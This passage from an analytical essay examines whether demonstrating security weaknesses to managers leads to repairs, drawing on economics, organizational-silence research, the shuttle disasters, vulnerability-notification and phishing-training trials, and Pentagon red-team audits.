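The model leaves out the manager's beliefs about who might exploit the weakness. After a demonstration, she knows of only one person who has. If she thinks he accounts for three quarters of the 8% risk, dismissing him appears to bring it back down to 2%. With s = 0.5, the apparent saving is $300,000. If the dismissal costs $20,000, her apparent net gain is $280,000, compared with $200,000 from the repair. Once he has gone, removing the remaining 2% risk would save her only $100,000, so the repair no longer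 seems worth buying.

The colonel's note to his staff followed much the same reasoning. That reasoning is mistaken because a demonstration should also raise the manager's estimate of the risk from everyone else with similar access.

She is sometimes right to worry about the demonstrator, though. A colleague who goes through locked files without asking has shown that he is willing to bypass restrictions, as well as that the lock is weak, and Schwartz at Intel had already ignored objections to his outside access. The danger is that she will fire the demonstrator instead of fixing the weakness.

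### When someone else bears the loss

In their 2006 review *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers when they fail.

Their best-known example is card fraud. When an American customer disputed a transaction, the bank generally had to give a refund or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take the complaints seriously. This only partly fits the simple model, in which a low s should mean low spending. The example suggests that an organization can spend heavily on security and still fail to act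 on warnings, but the two countries' banks differ in many ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Where s is small, an insider may achieve more by raising s than by raising p. Anderson and Moore cite work by Arora and colleagues, who found that software companies released fixes faster when flaws became public, although attacks also increased. An employee who demonstrates a weakness in front of the manager's boss is trying to apply similar pressure on a smaller scale, because the manager will then find it harder to leave the loss to others if a real thief comes later.

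The boss may also be the only person who can pay for a fix. A supervisor with no budget cannot buy new locks, however much a demonstration impresses her. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* suggests that organizations should consider a manager's authority and her incentives to leave things as they are before blaming her ego.

### Leaving, speaking up and keeping quiet

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain when the manager is likely to get a demonstration at all. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps them complaining for longer before they go. Harris, for example, used voice for years before joining a competitor. Leaders have more reason to listen to a critic who could leave and whom they would miss. But if leaving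 is too easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organization loses its best critics.

An uninvited demonstration is a risky form of voice, because the person could lose their job and possibly be prosecuted. Hirschman's account therefore suggests that it will come mostly from people who have tried ordinary warnings and do not want to leave. If employees resort to demonstrations mainly in organizations that ignore warnings, a comparison of outcomes will make demonstrations look ineffective, even if they work better than warnings would have there.

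Most employees may stay silent about problems they see. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title phrase to mean employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version for general readers, they report that 85 percent of the working business students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to speak openly.

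Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to managers' fear of bad news and to their seldom-stated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that senior management knows best and that agreement is healthy. Managers who feel threatened by criticism tend to ignore it, dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever gave it. They see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and more threatening than criticism from above. Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be worse in hierarchies with many levels and under top management teams that have been together for a long time.

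Rumour can also discourage people from speaking up. If someone dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the dissent was the reason, whether or not it was. One badly handled demonstration could therefore deter many ordinary warnings.

Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found that willingness to speak up can differ a great deal within one organization. In her earlier research at a hospital, a nurse told her that mistakes with toxic drugs were so serious that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team said, "You get put on trial!" In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or asking for help. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found more of this behaviour in teams with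 more psychological safety. Confidence in the team's ability did not predict this behaviour once she accounted for safety.

The study shows an association, so teams may have come to feel safe because they had already discussed errors without harm. Edmondson's subject also differs from this one. Admitting your own mistake puts your reputation at risk, while opening a colleague's safe puts hers at risk too, so a team that readily forgives admitted mistakes could still resent the demonstration.

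If she is right, responses should vary with the team and its leader as well as the company. One team might thank an insider for a demonstration that would lead to a disciplinary hearing in another.

### How a known danger comes to seem normal

Managers can also fail to act on a danger that everyone has discussed openly for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a rubber O-ring in a booster rocket. She later worked on the investigation into *Columbia*, which was lost in 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing. In both cases, NASA engineers had seen the problem on earlier flights and gradually came to accept it, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

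Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the warning signs came to seem less serious. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage might follow a damaged one, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became so frequent that engineers took them as proof that the machine was working as predicted. Senior reviewers depended on the project groups for information, so they mostly approved those groups' conclusions. The internal safety staff could not run independent tests.

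In the model's terms, each safe return lowered p, probably by too much. The shuttle flew 24 times without disaster before *Challenger*. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. A weak lock can likewise seem secure because no thief has tried it.

The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned against launching below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

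A few days after the *Columbia* accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the probable cause. That July, engineers fired a chunk of foam at a mock-up of the wing's edge and blew a 16-inch hole in it. *Foam impact test blows hole in shuttle wing panel* (Harwood, 2003) reported at the time that the test put to rest any remaining doubts about the foam. But investigators with official authority ran the test, and only after seven people had died. It shows that a demonstration can settle an argument about facts, but not that NASA would have stopped flying if a junior engineer had fired the foam a year earlier.

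Vaughan's history gives some reason to think it might have. NASA halted flights to repair clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but tolerated ambiguous ones. However, AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short official summary of Vaughan's book, describes a culture that minimized, explained away or dismissed unwanted test results. An organization can also get used to demonstrations, as Feynman's colleagues did.

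If Vaughan is right, a dramatic event will produce a burst of repairs, but many of them will fade unless the organization also changes who controls the money and the tests. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety work across NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at each centre still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other improvements.

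### The case for demonstrations and the case against

The main argument for a demonstration is that a manager can dismiss a warning as a false alarm but can't easily deny what she has been shown. If other people are watching, they each know that the others saw it too, so the manager can't quietly forget about it. This argument applies only if people doubt that the weakness is real, and such doubt was not the main obstacle Harris met at Microsoft.

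Critics of demonstrations can argue from the same fact. A warning lets the manager save face, because she can present the repair as her own idea. A demonstration removes that chance, and an audience makes it humiliating for her. Edmondson cites earlier research finding that people under threat become less flexible just when they need to adapt. If Morrison and Milliken are right, an embarrassed manager is also more likely to attack the demonstrator's credibility, which is easy to do when the demonstrator has just broken the rules.

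Legal exposure is another reason to expect trouble, though it can also encourage a fix. A dated report showing that an employee got in leaves a manager much less room than a vague memo to dispute later what she knew. She might repair the weakness at once so that nobody can accuse her of neglect, or she might discourage people from creating such records. The demonstrator may also have broken the law or exposed customers' data, in which case lawyers may take charge and treat the demonstration as an incident to investigate rather than a weakness to fix.

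Managers who already distrust employees will see an uninvited break-in as proof that they were right. They may then tighten control and consult people less. Morrison and Milliken argue that employees who feel shut out become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' suspicion. Colleagues may also turn against the demonstrator, as the staff at Oak Ridge did.

These arguments are compatible, since a demonstration could make both repair and punishment more likely. They do lead to different expectations in some comparisons:

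| Comparison | If being hard to deny matters most | If backfire matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration or a warning about the same weakness | More repairs after the demonstration, mainly where managers had doubted the weakness | No more repairs, and more punishment |
| The same demonstration with or without permission | Similar repairs | Fewer repairs and more punishment without permission |
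| A public or a private demonstration | More repairs when more people see it | More punishment when more people see it |
| Other employees afterwards | More warnings, because people have seen a problem fixed | Fewer warnings, especially if the demonstrator was punished |

Researchers can make some of these comparisons directly in experiments, but punishment is harder to study that way because it would be unethical to fire demonstrators at random.

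If the economists are right, even a convincing demonstration will often fail to bring about a fix when customers or another department bear the losses, and cheap, narrow fixes will be much more common than expensive, broad ones. If Vaughan is right, a second or third demonstration with no real attack in between will have less effect than the first, and testers who return several years later will find some of the old weaknesses back.

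## Experiments and surveys: does being shown a weakness change what people do?

If demonstrations work because nobody can deny them, they should lead to more repairs than warnings about the same weakness do. *Make Notifications Great Again* (Cetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2017) tested something close to this, but with outsiders writing to strangers rather than insiders demonstrating a weakness to their own managers.

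### A demonstration behind a link

The weakness concerned nameservers, the computers that tell browsers and mail programs where to find a domain such as example.com. Some operators had set up their nameservers so that anyone on the internet could change the records. An attacker could redirect a bank's visitors or e-mail to another machine by sending a single message.

The researchers randomly divided the people responsible for these nameservers into three groups. The first got no notice during the trial. The second got a warning by e-mail that explained the weakness and how to repair it. The third got the same e-mail with a link to a website where they could try the attack on their own domain. The site added a harmless new address to the domain's records, showed that it worked, and removed it after ten minutes.

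Cetin and colleagues ran the trial three times. They wrote first to the nameservers' operators, then to the domain owners, who are typically the operators' customers, and finally to the companies that ran the networks. The table gives the share of contacts who had made a repair by the end.

| Who got the notice | No notice | Warning only | Warning with demonstration link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameserver operators (19 days) | 5.0% | 14.2% | 18.4% |
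| Domain owners (19 days) | 4.6% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Network companies (13 days) | 3.3% | 8.1% | 14.6% |

Notices of either kind seem to have helped, though probably by less than it appears from the table. About seven in ten of the first e-mails to nameserver operators bounced. The researchers left out the people they could not reach, but they could not do the same for the group that got no notice. People with a working contact address may be more careful about security, so some of them might have made the repair without a notice.

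The comparison between the two kinds of notice is fairer, because the researchers excluded unreachable people from both groups. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the three campaigns. The paper gives identical test results for the first two campaigns, presumably a copying error, but the repair rates support the conclusion. Among nameserver operators, the repair rate was 4.1 percentage points higher in the demonstration group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +10, so the demonstration may have had no effect or may have helped a good deal.

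The result is uncertain partly because few recipients looked at the demonstration. Only 12% of the nameserver operators who got the link visited the site, along with 7% of the domain owners and 15% of the network companies. If seeing the demonstration raised a person's chance of making the repair by 20 percentage points, and 12% of the group saw it, the group's repair rate would rise by only 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points. A trial of this size would probably miss that.

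Even some visitors never saw the attack work. In the first campaign, 88 of the 192 attempts by visitors failed, often because they had typed the nameserver's name instead of the domain.

Almost 60% of the operators who visited the site made the repair within 19 days, compared with about 10% of those who did not. Cetin and colleagues think the difference is more likely to be because the visitors were already more willing to act than because of the demonstration. Operators were randomly assigned to receive the link, but those who received it chose whether to use it.

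The trial therefore shows that *offering* strangers a demonstration by e-mail does little. It is much weaker evidence about an insider who opens a colleague's safe in front of him, because the colleague does not have to click a link. He also knows who the demonstrator is, whereas a link in an unexpected e-mail about security looks rather like an attack.

The three campaigns also tested the economists' argument about who bears the loss. An attack would hurt a domain's owner more than the nameserver's operator, so owners should have had more reason to press for a repair. But notices to owners led to repairs in about 11% of cases, compared with 16% for notices to operators. Many owners would have had to pass the request on to their provider, and that extra step may have cancelled out their stronger incentive. An employee who shows a weakness to the people it endangers, instead of the person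 who can repair it, may face the same problem.

### Many repairs would have happened anyway

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a larger trial in early 2016, reported in *Hey, You Have a Problem*. They found 43,865 websites running WordPress, a popular publishing program, with at least one known flaw that a newer version would fix. They randomly assigned four fifths of the sites to get notices through different channels, such as the site's registered owner or hosting company, and sent none to the rest.

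About a month later, 25.8% of the sites in the notice groups were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23.3% in the group without notices. Most of the repairs in that group came from owners' routine WordPress updates. The notices accounted for about 2.5 percentage points, or one in ten of the repairs in the notice groups.

The same researchers also studied 925 popular websites with a flaw that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. As far as they knew, nobody had told these sites about the flaw, and no ready-made update existed. Each report included a working demonstration, a link that made a harmless alert box appear on the owner's own site. After a month, 12.6% of the sites in the notice groups had fixed the flaw, compared with 2.2% of the others.

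That is a far bigger difference, but the demonstration may not be the reason. These owners were learning something new, while many WordPress owners would have updated anyway. The trial also compared owners who were shown the flaw only with owners who were told nothing, so it can't establish whether a demonstration works better than a description alone.

Nine of these popular sites had the same flaw because they used the same outside component, and all nine became safe on the day its supplier repaired it, which was something like a broad fix. By chance, all nine were in the notice groups. Without them the repair rate would have been about 11.4%, so they do not explain most of the difference. In the WordPress part of the trial, one administrator who got a notice about a single site repaired several at once. Such extra repairs improve security, but some can fall in the comparison group and make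 the notices look less effective.

Most of the notices probably never reached anybody. Stock and colleagues could confirm receipt of only 5.8% of their 35,832 reports. When an owner did read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), which found that letters worked better than e-mails, lists undeliverable messages and distrustful recipients among the problems in many such trials. According to *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), finding the right contacts remains a serious difficulty. An insider usually has an advantage here because she knows whom to tell.

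Notices had a clearer effect after Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in April 2014 and let attackers read a server's memory. Three weeks later, researchers notified a randomly chosen half of the network contacts responsible for servers that were still vulnerable. After eight days, 39.5% of these contacts had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of those not yet notified. Cetin and colleagues cite this result as a 47% higher rate of patching, which is the relative difference; the absolute difference is 12.7 percentage points. After the second half were notified, the two groups soon converged at about 57%, so the first notices mainly brought repairs forward.

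All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done some repairs, so ignorance was apparently not what had kept them from fixing the rest. Several said that they did not control the remaining servers or that their own scans had missed them. Demonstrating that Heartbleed was dangerous would not have helped operators who lacked control of the servers, and those whose scans had missed some needed only a list of the affected ones.

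The amount of work a fix takes may matter more than proof of the weakness. *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation* (Mirian, 2023) reports that the patch rate rose from 3% to 78% after notices were redesigned to give system administrators less work. Unless the new notices were assigned at random, other changes may account for some of that rise. Still, it is much bigger than any Cetin and colleagues got from adding a demonstration. It also fits the simple model of the manager's decision, in which making a repair easier can change the outcome.

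There is also some evidence that an audience helps. Cetin and colleagues describe a study by Tang and colleagues, who publicly ranked one group of organizations by how much spam came from their networks and kept the results for another group private. Spam from the ranked group fell by 15.9%. This was a quasi-experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The rankings also came from an outside website, whereas an organization can fire an insider who demonstrates a weakness.

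### Showing employees that they fell for a trick

In a phishing attack, someone sends a deceptive e-mail to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give away a password. Many companies send their own staff harmless imitations. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake and how to avoid it. The company has approved these tests, but an employee who clicks gets an unexpected demonstration of a weakness in her own behaviour.

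*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the US trial that comes nearest to isolating the effect of that page. UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent 19,789 employees one imitation attack a month for eight months. It had randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups saw different training pages when they clicked, while the fifth saw an ordinary error message and so did not learn that they had been fooled.

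On average, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those who saw the error message. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between e-mails. A false request to reset an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a supposed change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once.

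Employees paid little attention to the explanation. More than half the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed the training in only 24% of visits. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later attack than those who saw one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson may have taught them something, partly because people who completed a static page did no better. But people who finish an interactive lesson may be more careful to begin with, as the visitors to the nameserver demonstration may have been.

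A longer trial found that a training page made employees more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which each received eight imitation attacks. Half of them, chosen at random, would see a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. They went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, about 27% more than the other half's 2,155.

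A questionnaire suggested a possible reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad e-mails. Some may have thought the page had stopped a real attack. However, only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited gave complete answers, and they may not be typical. If this explanation is right, showing employees a weakness in their own behaviour made them more confident in the company's defences.

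In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) then tried to separate the parts of such a demonstration. They randomly assigned 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland to nine groups and sent them three imitation attacks over six weeks. One group saw the training page straight after a failure. Employees in another group who failed got no immediate lesson, but the next morning they received an e-mail, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A comparison group never learned that they had failed.

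Among the employees in each group who failed at least once, the later results were:

| | Clicked on two e-mails | Clicked on all three | Gave details to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never told | 37.0% | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 33.1% | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| E-mail copied to manager | 26.5% | 6.6% | 1.5% |

The e-mail copied to the manager reduced repeated clicking more than the training page did. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from the reminder, since employees rarely read the lesson. That is plausible, but the e-mail also contained a threat and went to the manager, and the trial cannot show which of these three elements mattered most. The most striking difference in the table is also based on very few people. The 7.9% who gave their details to all three e-mails were ten of 127 employees, and the 0.7% was one of 151.

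The two trials by the Lain group had opposite results, which may be partly because they differed in length. A reminder that wears off after a few weeks can help in a six-week trial and make no difference over 15 months. That would not explain why the trained employees in the longer trial did *worse*, though, and the difference between the trials may be related to how each company's staff understood the page.

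*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,341 university employees and 17 imitation attacks between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one e-mail clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these differences, the study estimates that clicking and then receiving the lesson raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

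This study was not randomized, and everyone who clicked saw a page, so it cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. It does suggest that the page's content mattered, because the increase largely disappeared when the page explicitly asked people to report suspicious e-mails. A demonstration may be more useful if it tells people what to do than if it only shows them their mistake.

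### Why managers might respond differently

An employee who has learned from a phishing test must still notice each new deceptive e-mail while doing her job. A manager who learns that a lock is weak can replace it, and the new lock works even when everyone is busy. The small effects in the phishing trials are therefore what one would expect if attention is hard to change. They don't show that demonstrations fail to persuade people who can buy a lasting repair.

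The 15-month trial included such a repair. The company added a caution label to the top of the imitation attacks for two thirds of the employees, again chosen at random. Employees who saw no label clicked 3,964 times, those who saw a short label 1,427 times, and those who saw a more detailed label 1,289 times. The three groups were about the same size, so the labels cut clicking by roughly two thirds, while the training page seems to have increased it.

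The labels would probably be less effective in everyday use. During the trial the company put them only on its own imitation attacks, so employees may have learned that a label meant a test. Even so, a security department can add labels for everyone, which a single employee cannot do.

A small improvement in each person may also do little for the organization. Suppose an attacker e-mails 100 employees, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of clicking, and one click is enough to let the attacker in. The chance that at least one employee clicks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is above 99.9%. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 points, to 8.3%, the chance of at least one click becomes 1 − 0.917¹⁰⁰, which is still above 99.9%. This gives managers a reason to spend money on labels, or on a system in which one click does less damage.

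Managers may respond no better than their staff, however, since they are also busy and may also close the page after ten seconds. Being shown a weakness in person by a colleague is also much more embarrassing than seeing a web page in private, so the phishing trials are weak evidence of how managers treat people who demonstrate weaknesses.

Phishing tests also demonstrate weaknesses to managers. The security department at UC San Diego Health could see that more than half of the staff had clicked on something in the tests. Ho and colleagues measured what the staff did next, but not whether such figures led managers to spend money on better defences. Lain and colleagues cite earlier research in which organizations wanted simple numbers from these tests more than they wanted to educate staff. If so, a company could repeat the tests every month for years and use them mainly to report figures.

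### Questionnaires, angry replies and threats to sue

People respond more favourably to demonstrations in surveys than in practice. Of the 25 people who answered Cetin and colleagues' survey, all 12 who had received only a warning said that a demonstration site would have been useful, and 10 of the 13 who had been offered one said it was. Yet at most about 15% of the people given a link had visited the site. With so few answers, mostly from people interested enough to reply, the survey is little more than anecdotal, as the researchers acknowledge.

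Nine of the 20 respondents in the first two campaigns said they had already tried to fix the problem before the notice came. Some organizations are therefore still vulnerable after attempting a repair. For them, a demonstration might be most useful for showing that the repair had not worked.

Employees in the Swiss company were mostly positive about its phishing tests. Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 of about 200 people the company invited, and caution that these volunteers may have been unusually well disposed. The company had also run such tests for years, so its staff were used to them. An organization's first demonstration could cause much more offence.

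The notice trials provoked a few legal threats, even though the researchers worked for universities and wrote politely. On the second day of the WordPress trial, a hosting company threatened to sue Stock and colleagues' university unless the researchers immediately stopped examining its network. Some site owners reported that their hosting companies had responded to the notice by threatening to take their sites down unless they repaired them quickly. These owners may not have known how to make the repair.

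Cetin and colleagues received 23 replies from people, five of them negative. Two complained about the scans, one threatened to sue the researchers, one claimed to have reported them to somebody, and one sent what the researchers called "a rather unimaginative insult". After the Heartbleed notices, 54 of the 59 human-written replies were positive, and two questioned whether the scan was legal.

Few of the thousands of notices drew threats, but most recipients never saw the message or ignored it, so they had no reason to threaten the sender. A university researcher also has less to fear from the recipient than an employee would.

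When a company's leaders commission a phishing test, any punishment falls on the employees who fail it, not on the people who run it. According to Lain and colleagues, some companies cut off internet access for employees who fail until they complete their training, and at some companies these employees can risk losing their jobs. UC San Diego Health, however, promised its staff that their results would not affect their employment. In an uninvited insider demonstration, the demonstrator has reason to fear punishment, because the person with the weakness is often the more powerful of the two.

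Fear of punishment can discourage ordinary warnings too, so it matters whether a good response encourages people to report more. The 15-month trial offers a hint that it does. Employees had a button for reporting suspicious e-mails. Half were always told the result, and the other half were told only when they had reported a harmless e-mail by mistake. Lain and colleagues found that people who learned they had correctly spotted an attack went on to report more. But the comparison group included people who could have received this positive feedback but had only ever reported harmless e-mails. More skilful or active reporters were more likely to receive it, which could account for some of the difference.

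### The missing trial

None of these trials compares an insider's demonstration with a warning inside an organization. The phishing trials took place at work but tested individual habits, and the notice trials tested people who could make repairs but had no working relationship with the sender. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls the phishing simulation the "canonical" field experiment in companies, but it measures what ordinary staff do, not what a manager does when shown a weakness.

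A direct test would start with a list of real weaknesses that security staff at one organization, or preferably several, had confirmed but not yet reported to the managers responsible. The researchers would randomly assign each manager to get either a written warning or a live demonstration of the same kind of weakness. They might leave a third group of minor weaknesses unreported for a few weeks to measure how many would be repaired anyway. After three months and again after a year, testers who did not know which managers had seen a demonstration would check for the same weakness and for similar ones nearby. Checking for similar weaknesses is necessary to detect a broad fix.

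Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Under the usual standards of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

weaknesses, where p₁ and p₂ are the two repair rates. If managers repaired 45% of weaknesses after a warning and 60% after a demonstration, the trial would need about 170 in each group. If the demonstration raised the rate only to 50%, it would need about 1,560. The true numbers would be higher still, because one manager's decisions about several weaknesses are likely to resemble each other.

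Permission is a harder problem than size. If leaders approve the demonstration, it becomes an authorized test, but without their approval the researchers may be committing a crime. One possible compromise is to follow the model of phishing trials, in which the company approves the deception and employees learn about it afterwards. Senior leaders could approve a demonstration that the manager believed was uninvited. This deception would be much more personal than a fake e-mail, and an ethics committee would want to be sure that no manager could punish the demonstrator before learning the truth.

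That protection would also prevent a trial from measuring how often demonstrators really lose their jobs, or how their colleagues behave after seeing it happen, although it could still record whether a manager asked for disciplinary action. And if the demonstrators were volunteers or actors, the trial would not include the frustrated employees whose earlier warnings had been ignored.

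## What happens after authorized tests: government audits and penetration-test records

Records from auditors and testing companies cover thousands of weaknesses found in authorized tests, and a large share of them stayed open. Leaders who approved a test in advance can hardly blame the testers for breaking in, so resentment of the people who expose weaknesses is probably not the main reason organizations leave them open.

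### The Pentagon's red teams

The US Department of Defense has red teams that break into military networks and bases, normally because the organization in charge has asked them to. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, followed up tests by teams from the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the National Security Agency (NSA) in *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012).

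Each test had written rules of engagement, and the auditors found that the red teams had followed them. The tested organizations had still fixed only 44 of 59 weaknesses (75%), and five of the six had left at least one open. The auditors visited sites to check the fixes, so the figure is more reliable than managers' own reports would be. They could not check the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise* because it was at sea and the Navy's testers could not reach its network from shore.

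Most of the reasons for leaving weaknesses unfixed were mundane. At the National Guard's Kansas headquarters, testers found diagrams of a secret network on an unclassified network's shared drive. The red team's commander thought that briefing the chief information officer was enough and never wrote a report, so the head of the communications branch didn't know that the diagrams were a finding. They were still on the drive when the auditors came. Kansas had fixed only five of its ten weaknesses. It had no money to hire a contractor to monitor what employees posted online, and after ten months it was still working with another agency on a way to limit staff to approved websites.

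At Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, staff wore their badges visibly outside the base's facilities. The auditors linked this to guards' difficulty in recognizing false credentials. The base gave its staff more training, but six months later the auditors found that it had not worked and that the rule against displaying badges outside was hard to enforce. Like phishing training, the fix relied on everyone remembering a precaution, in this case hiding their badges.

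Some findings were dropped before a manager had to decide what to do about them. The red team at Kirtland briefed the base commander on 28 findings but put only 14 in its written report, because the team's own commander thought the rest were too minor. The auditors disagreed, since one omitted finding was secret information stored on a non-secret network. The Navy's red team attached a standard list of recommendations to its reports on two groups of ships, because earlier tests had found similar problems and a template saved time. The earlier tests had apparently not led the Navy to make a broad fix.

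The Army and Air Force teams had also agreed not to show their reports to anyone outside the tested organization, so that others would not learn its weaknesses. This promise may make commanders more willing to invite testers. But if 20 bases have the same bad lock and each keeps its report private, nobody who could replace all 20 locks will find out. The auditors recommended that the teams share reports with central agencies and use a standard format that includes every finding.

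They also recommended that tested organizations keep a written plan for each weakness, with a responsible person, a budget and a date. None of the six had tracked and reported its weaknesses properly, partly because officials regarded the tests as internal matters. One Army office wrote its plan only after the auditors visited, more than a year after the test. By then it had fixed one of three weaknesses, and the people responsible for tracking them had left.

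### Had anything changed by 2020, or by 2026?

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) examined weaknesses from the first audit and newer ones that red teams had found during exercises and tests of new equipment. The organizations had fixed some, partly fixed others and left the rest unfixed. The public summary gives no totals, but it mentions that Southern Command, which is responsible for military operations in Central and South America, sent evidence of work on 19 of 41 vulnerabilities.

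The auditors gave several reasons. Organizations had not worked out how much each weakness mattered to their mission, had not set aside resources for repairs, or had not passed the red team's report to the people who needed it. Nobody in the department was responsible for making sure repairs happened, and nobody held organizations to account when they didn't. In the simple model of a manager's decision, this lack of accountability lowers s, the share of the loss that falls on her unit. A commander may never face consequences for leaving a weakness open, but has to fund a repair from this year's budget.

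The auditors asked the Secretary of Defense to put one organization in charge of broad fixes. It would look through red-team reports for weaknesses that many units shared, develop common repairs, and make sure that units paid to fix the riskiest weaknesses first.

Of the 14 recommendations in the 2020 audit, the inspector general classed 13 as "resolved" and one as "closed." The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) defines "resolved" to mean only that management has agreed to act or has proposed a suitable action, and "closed" to mean that auditors have verified the work. The department had also agreed with every recommendation in 2012.

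In June 2026, the online record of the DoD Office of Inspector General (2020) audit still listed four recommendations as open. One was for Southern Command to rank its unfixed vulnerabilities, repair the high-risk ones and make plans for those it could not repair immediately. The other three concerned the number of red teams, their training and their tools. The department had apparently completed the other ten recommendations in the six years since the audit.

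*Lessons Learned from DoW OIG Reports on Cyber Vulnerability and Patch Management* (June 29, 2026), from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War (DoW), covers 12 reports issued between March 2019 and May 2026. Those reports made 41 recommendations about finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The auditors had closed 35 of them (85%) but still reported the same kinds of weakness recurring across the department. A recommendation usually covers one process in one organization, so auditors can close it once the work is done and then find the same problem in another organization.

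This summary only partly supports the idea that the red-team pattern lasted. The 2020 follow-up is itself one of the 12 reports, and most of the others concern routine scanning and software updates rather than red teams. The auditors also chose reports that discussed the problem, so the collection cannot show how many parts of the department manage well.

The causes have changed little, though. In 2026 the inspector general's office examined five Air Force installations that the department considers critical. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, all five lacked people with enough cybersecurity expertise to make some of the repairs. Most owners of the affected control systems had never heard about vulnerabilities they could have addressed, just as the branch chief in Kansas had not heard about his diagrams.

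The 2025 audit shows how a plan that everyone has agreed on can end up with no one responsible for it. The audit concerned flaws a supplier had announced rather than a red-team test. The department ordered its units to deal with flawed remote-access devices made by Ivanti, but one unit missed its devices because its inventory still listed them under Juniper, an earlier manufacturer. After the department found them, it let the unit keep using them temporarily under certain precautions, but the unit did not take them all. Officials at the intermediate command described themselves as a "middle man", and others assumed that the headquarters that had approved the plan was monitoring the devices, but headquarters had no process for doing so.

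### Weapons with the same flaws at the next test

Attacking a system again after an earlier test is a tougher check than an ordinary audit of whether the organization did what it promised. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two such attacks. GAO reviewed tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. In one case, the military had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test, and the new test team used vulnerabilities from that test to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution but for some reason nobody had implemented it, which they attributed to contractor error. In the other case, the test team got in using ten vulnerabilities from earlier tests.

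These GAO examples show that weaknesses found in one authorized test can stay open until the next testers use them to take control of the system. They are not averages, so they don't establish that the military fixes 5% of what testers find.

Some demonstrations were hard to ignore. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Yet some officials questioned whether such tests were realistic, because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organizations and NSA officials answered that real attackers have more time and money, and that the extra help lets a short test imitate a capable enemy. Officials can accept that a weakness exists and still doubt that a real attacker could get the chance to use it.

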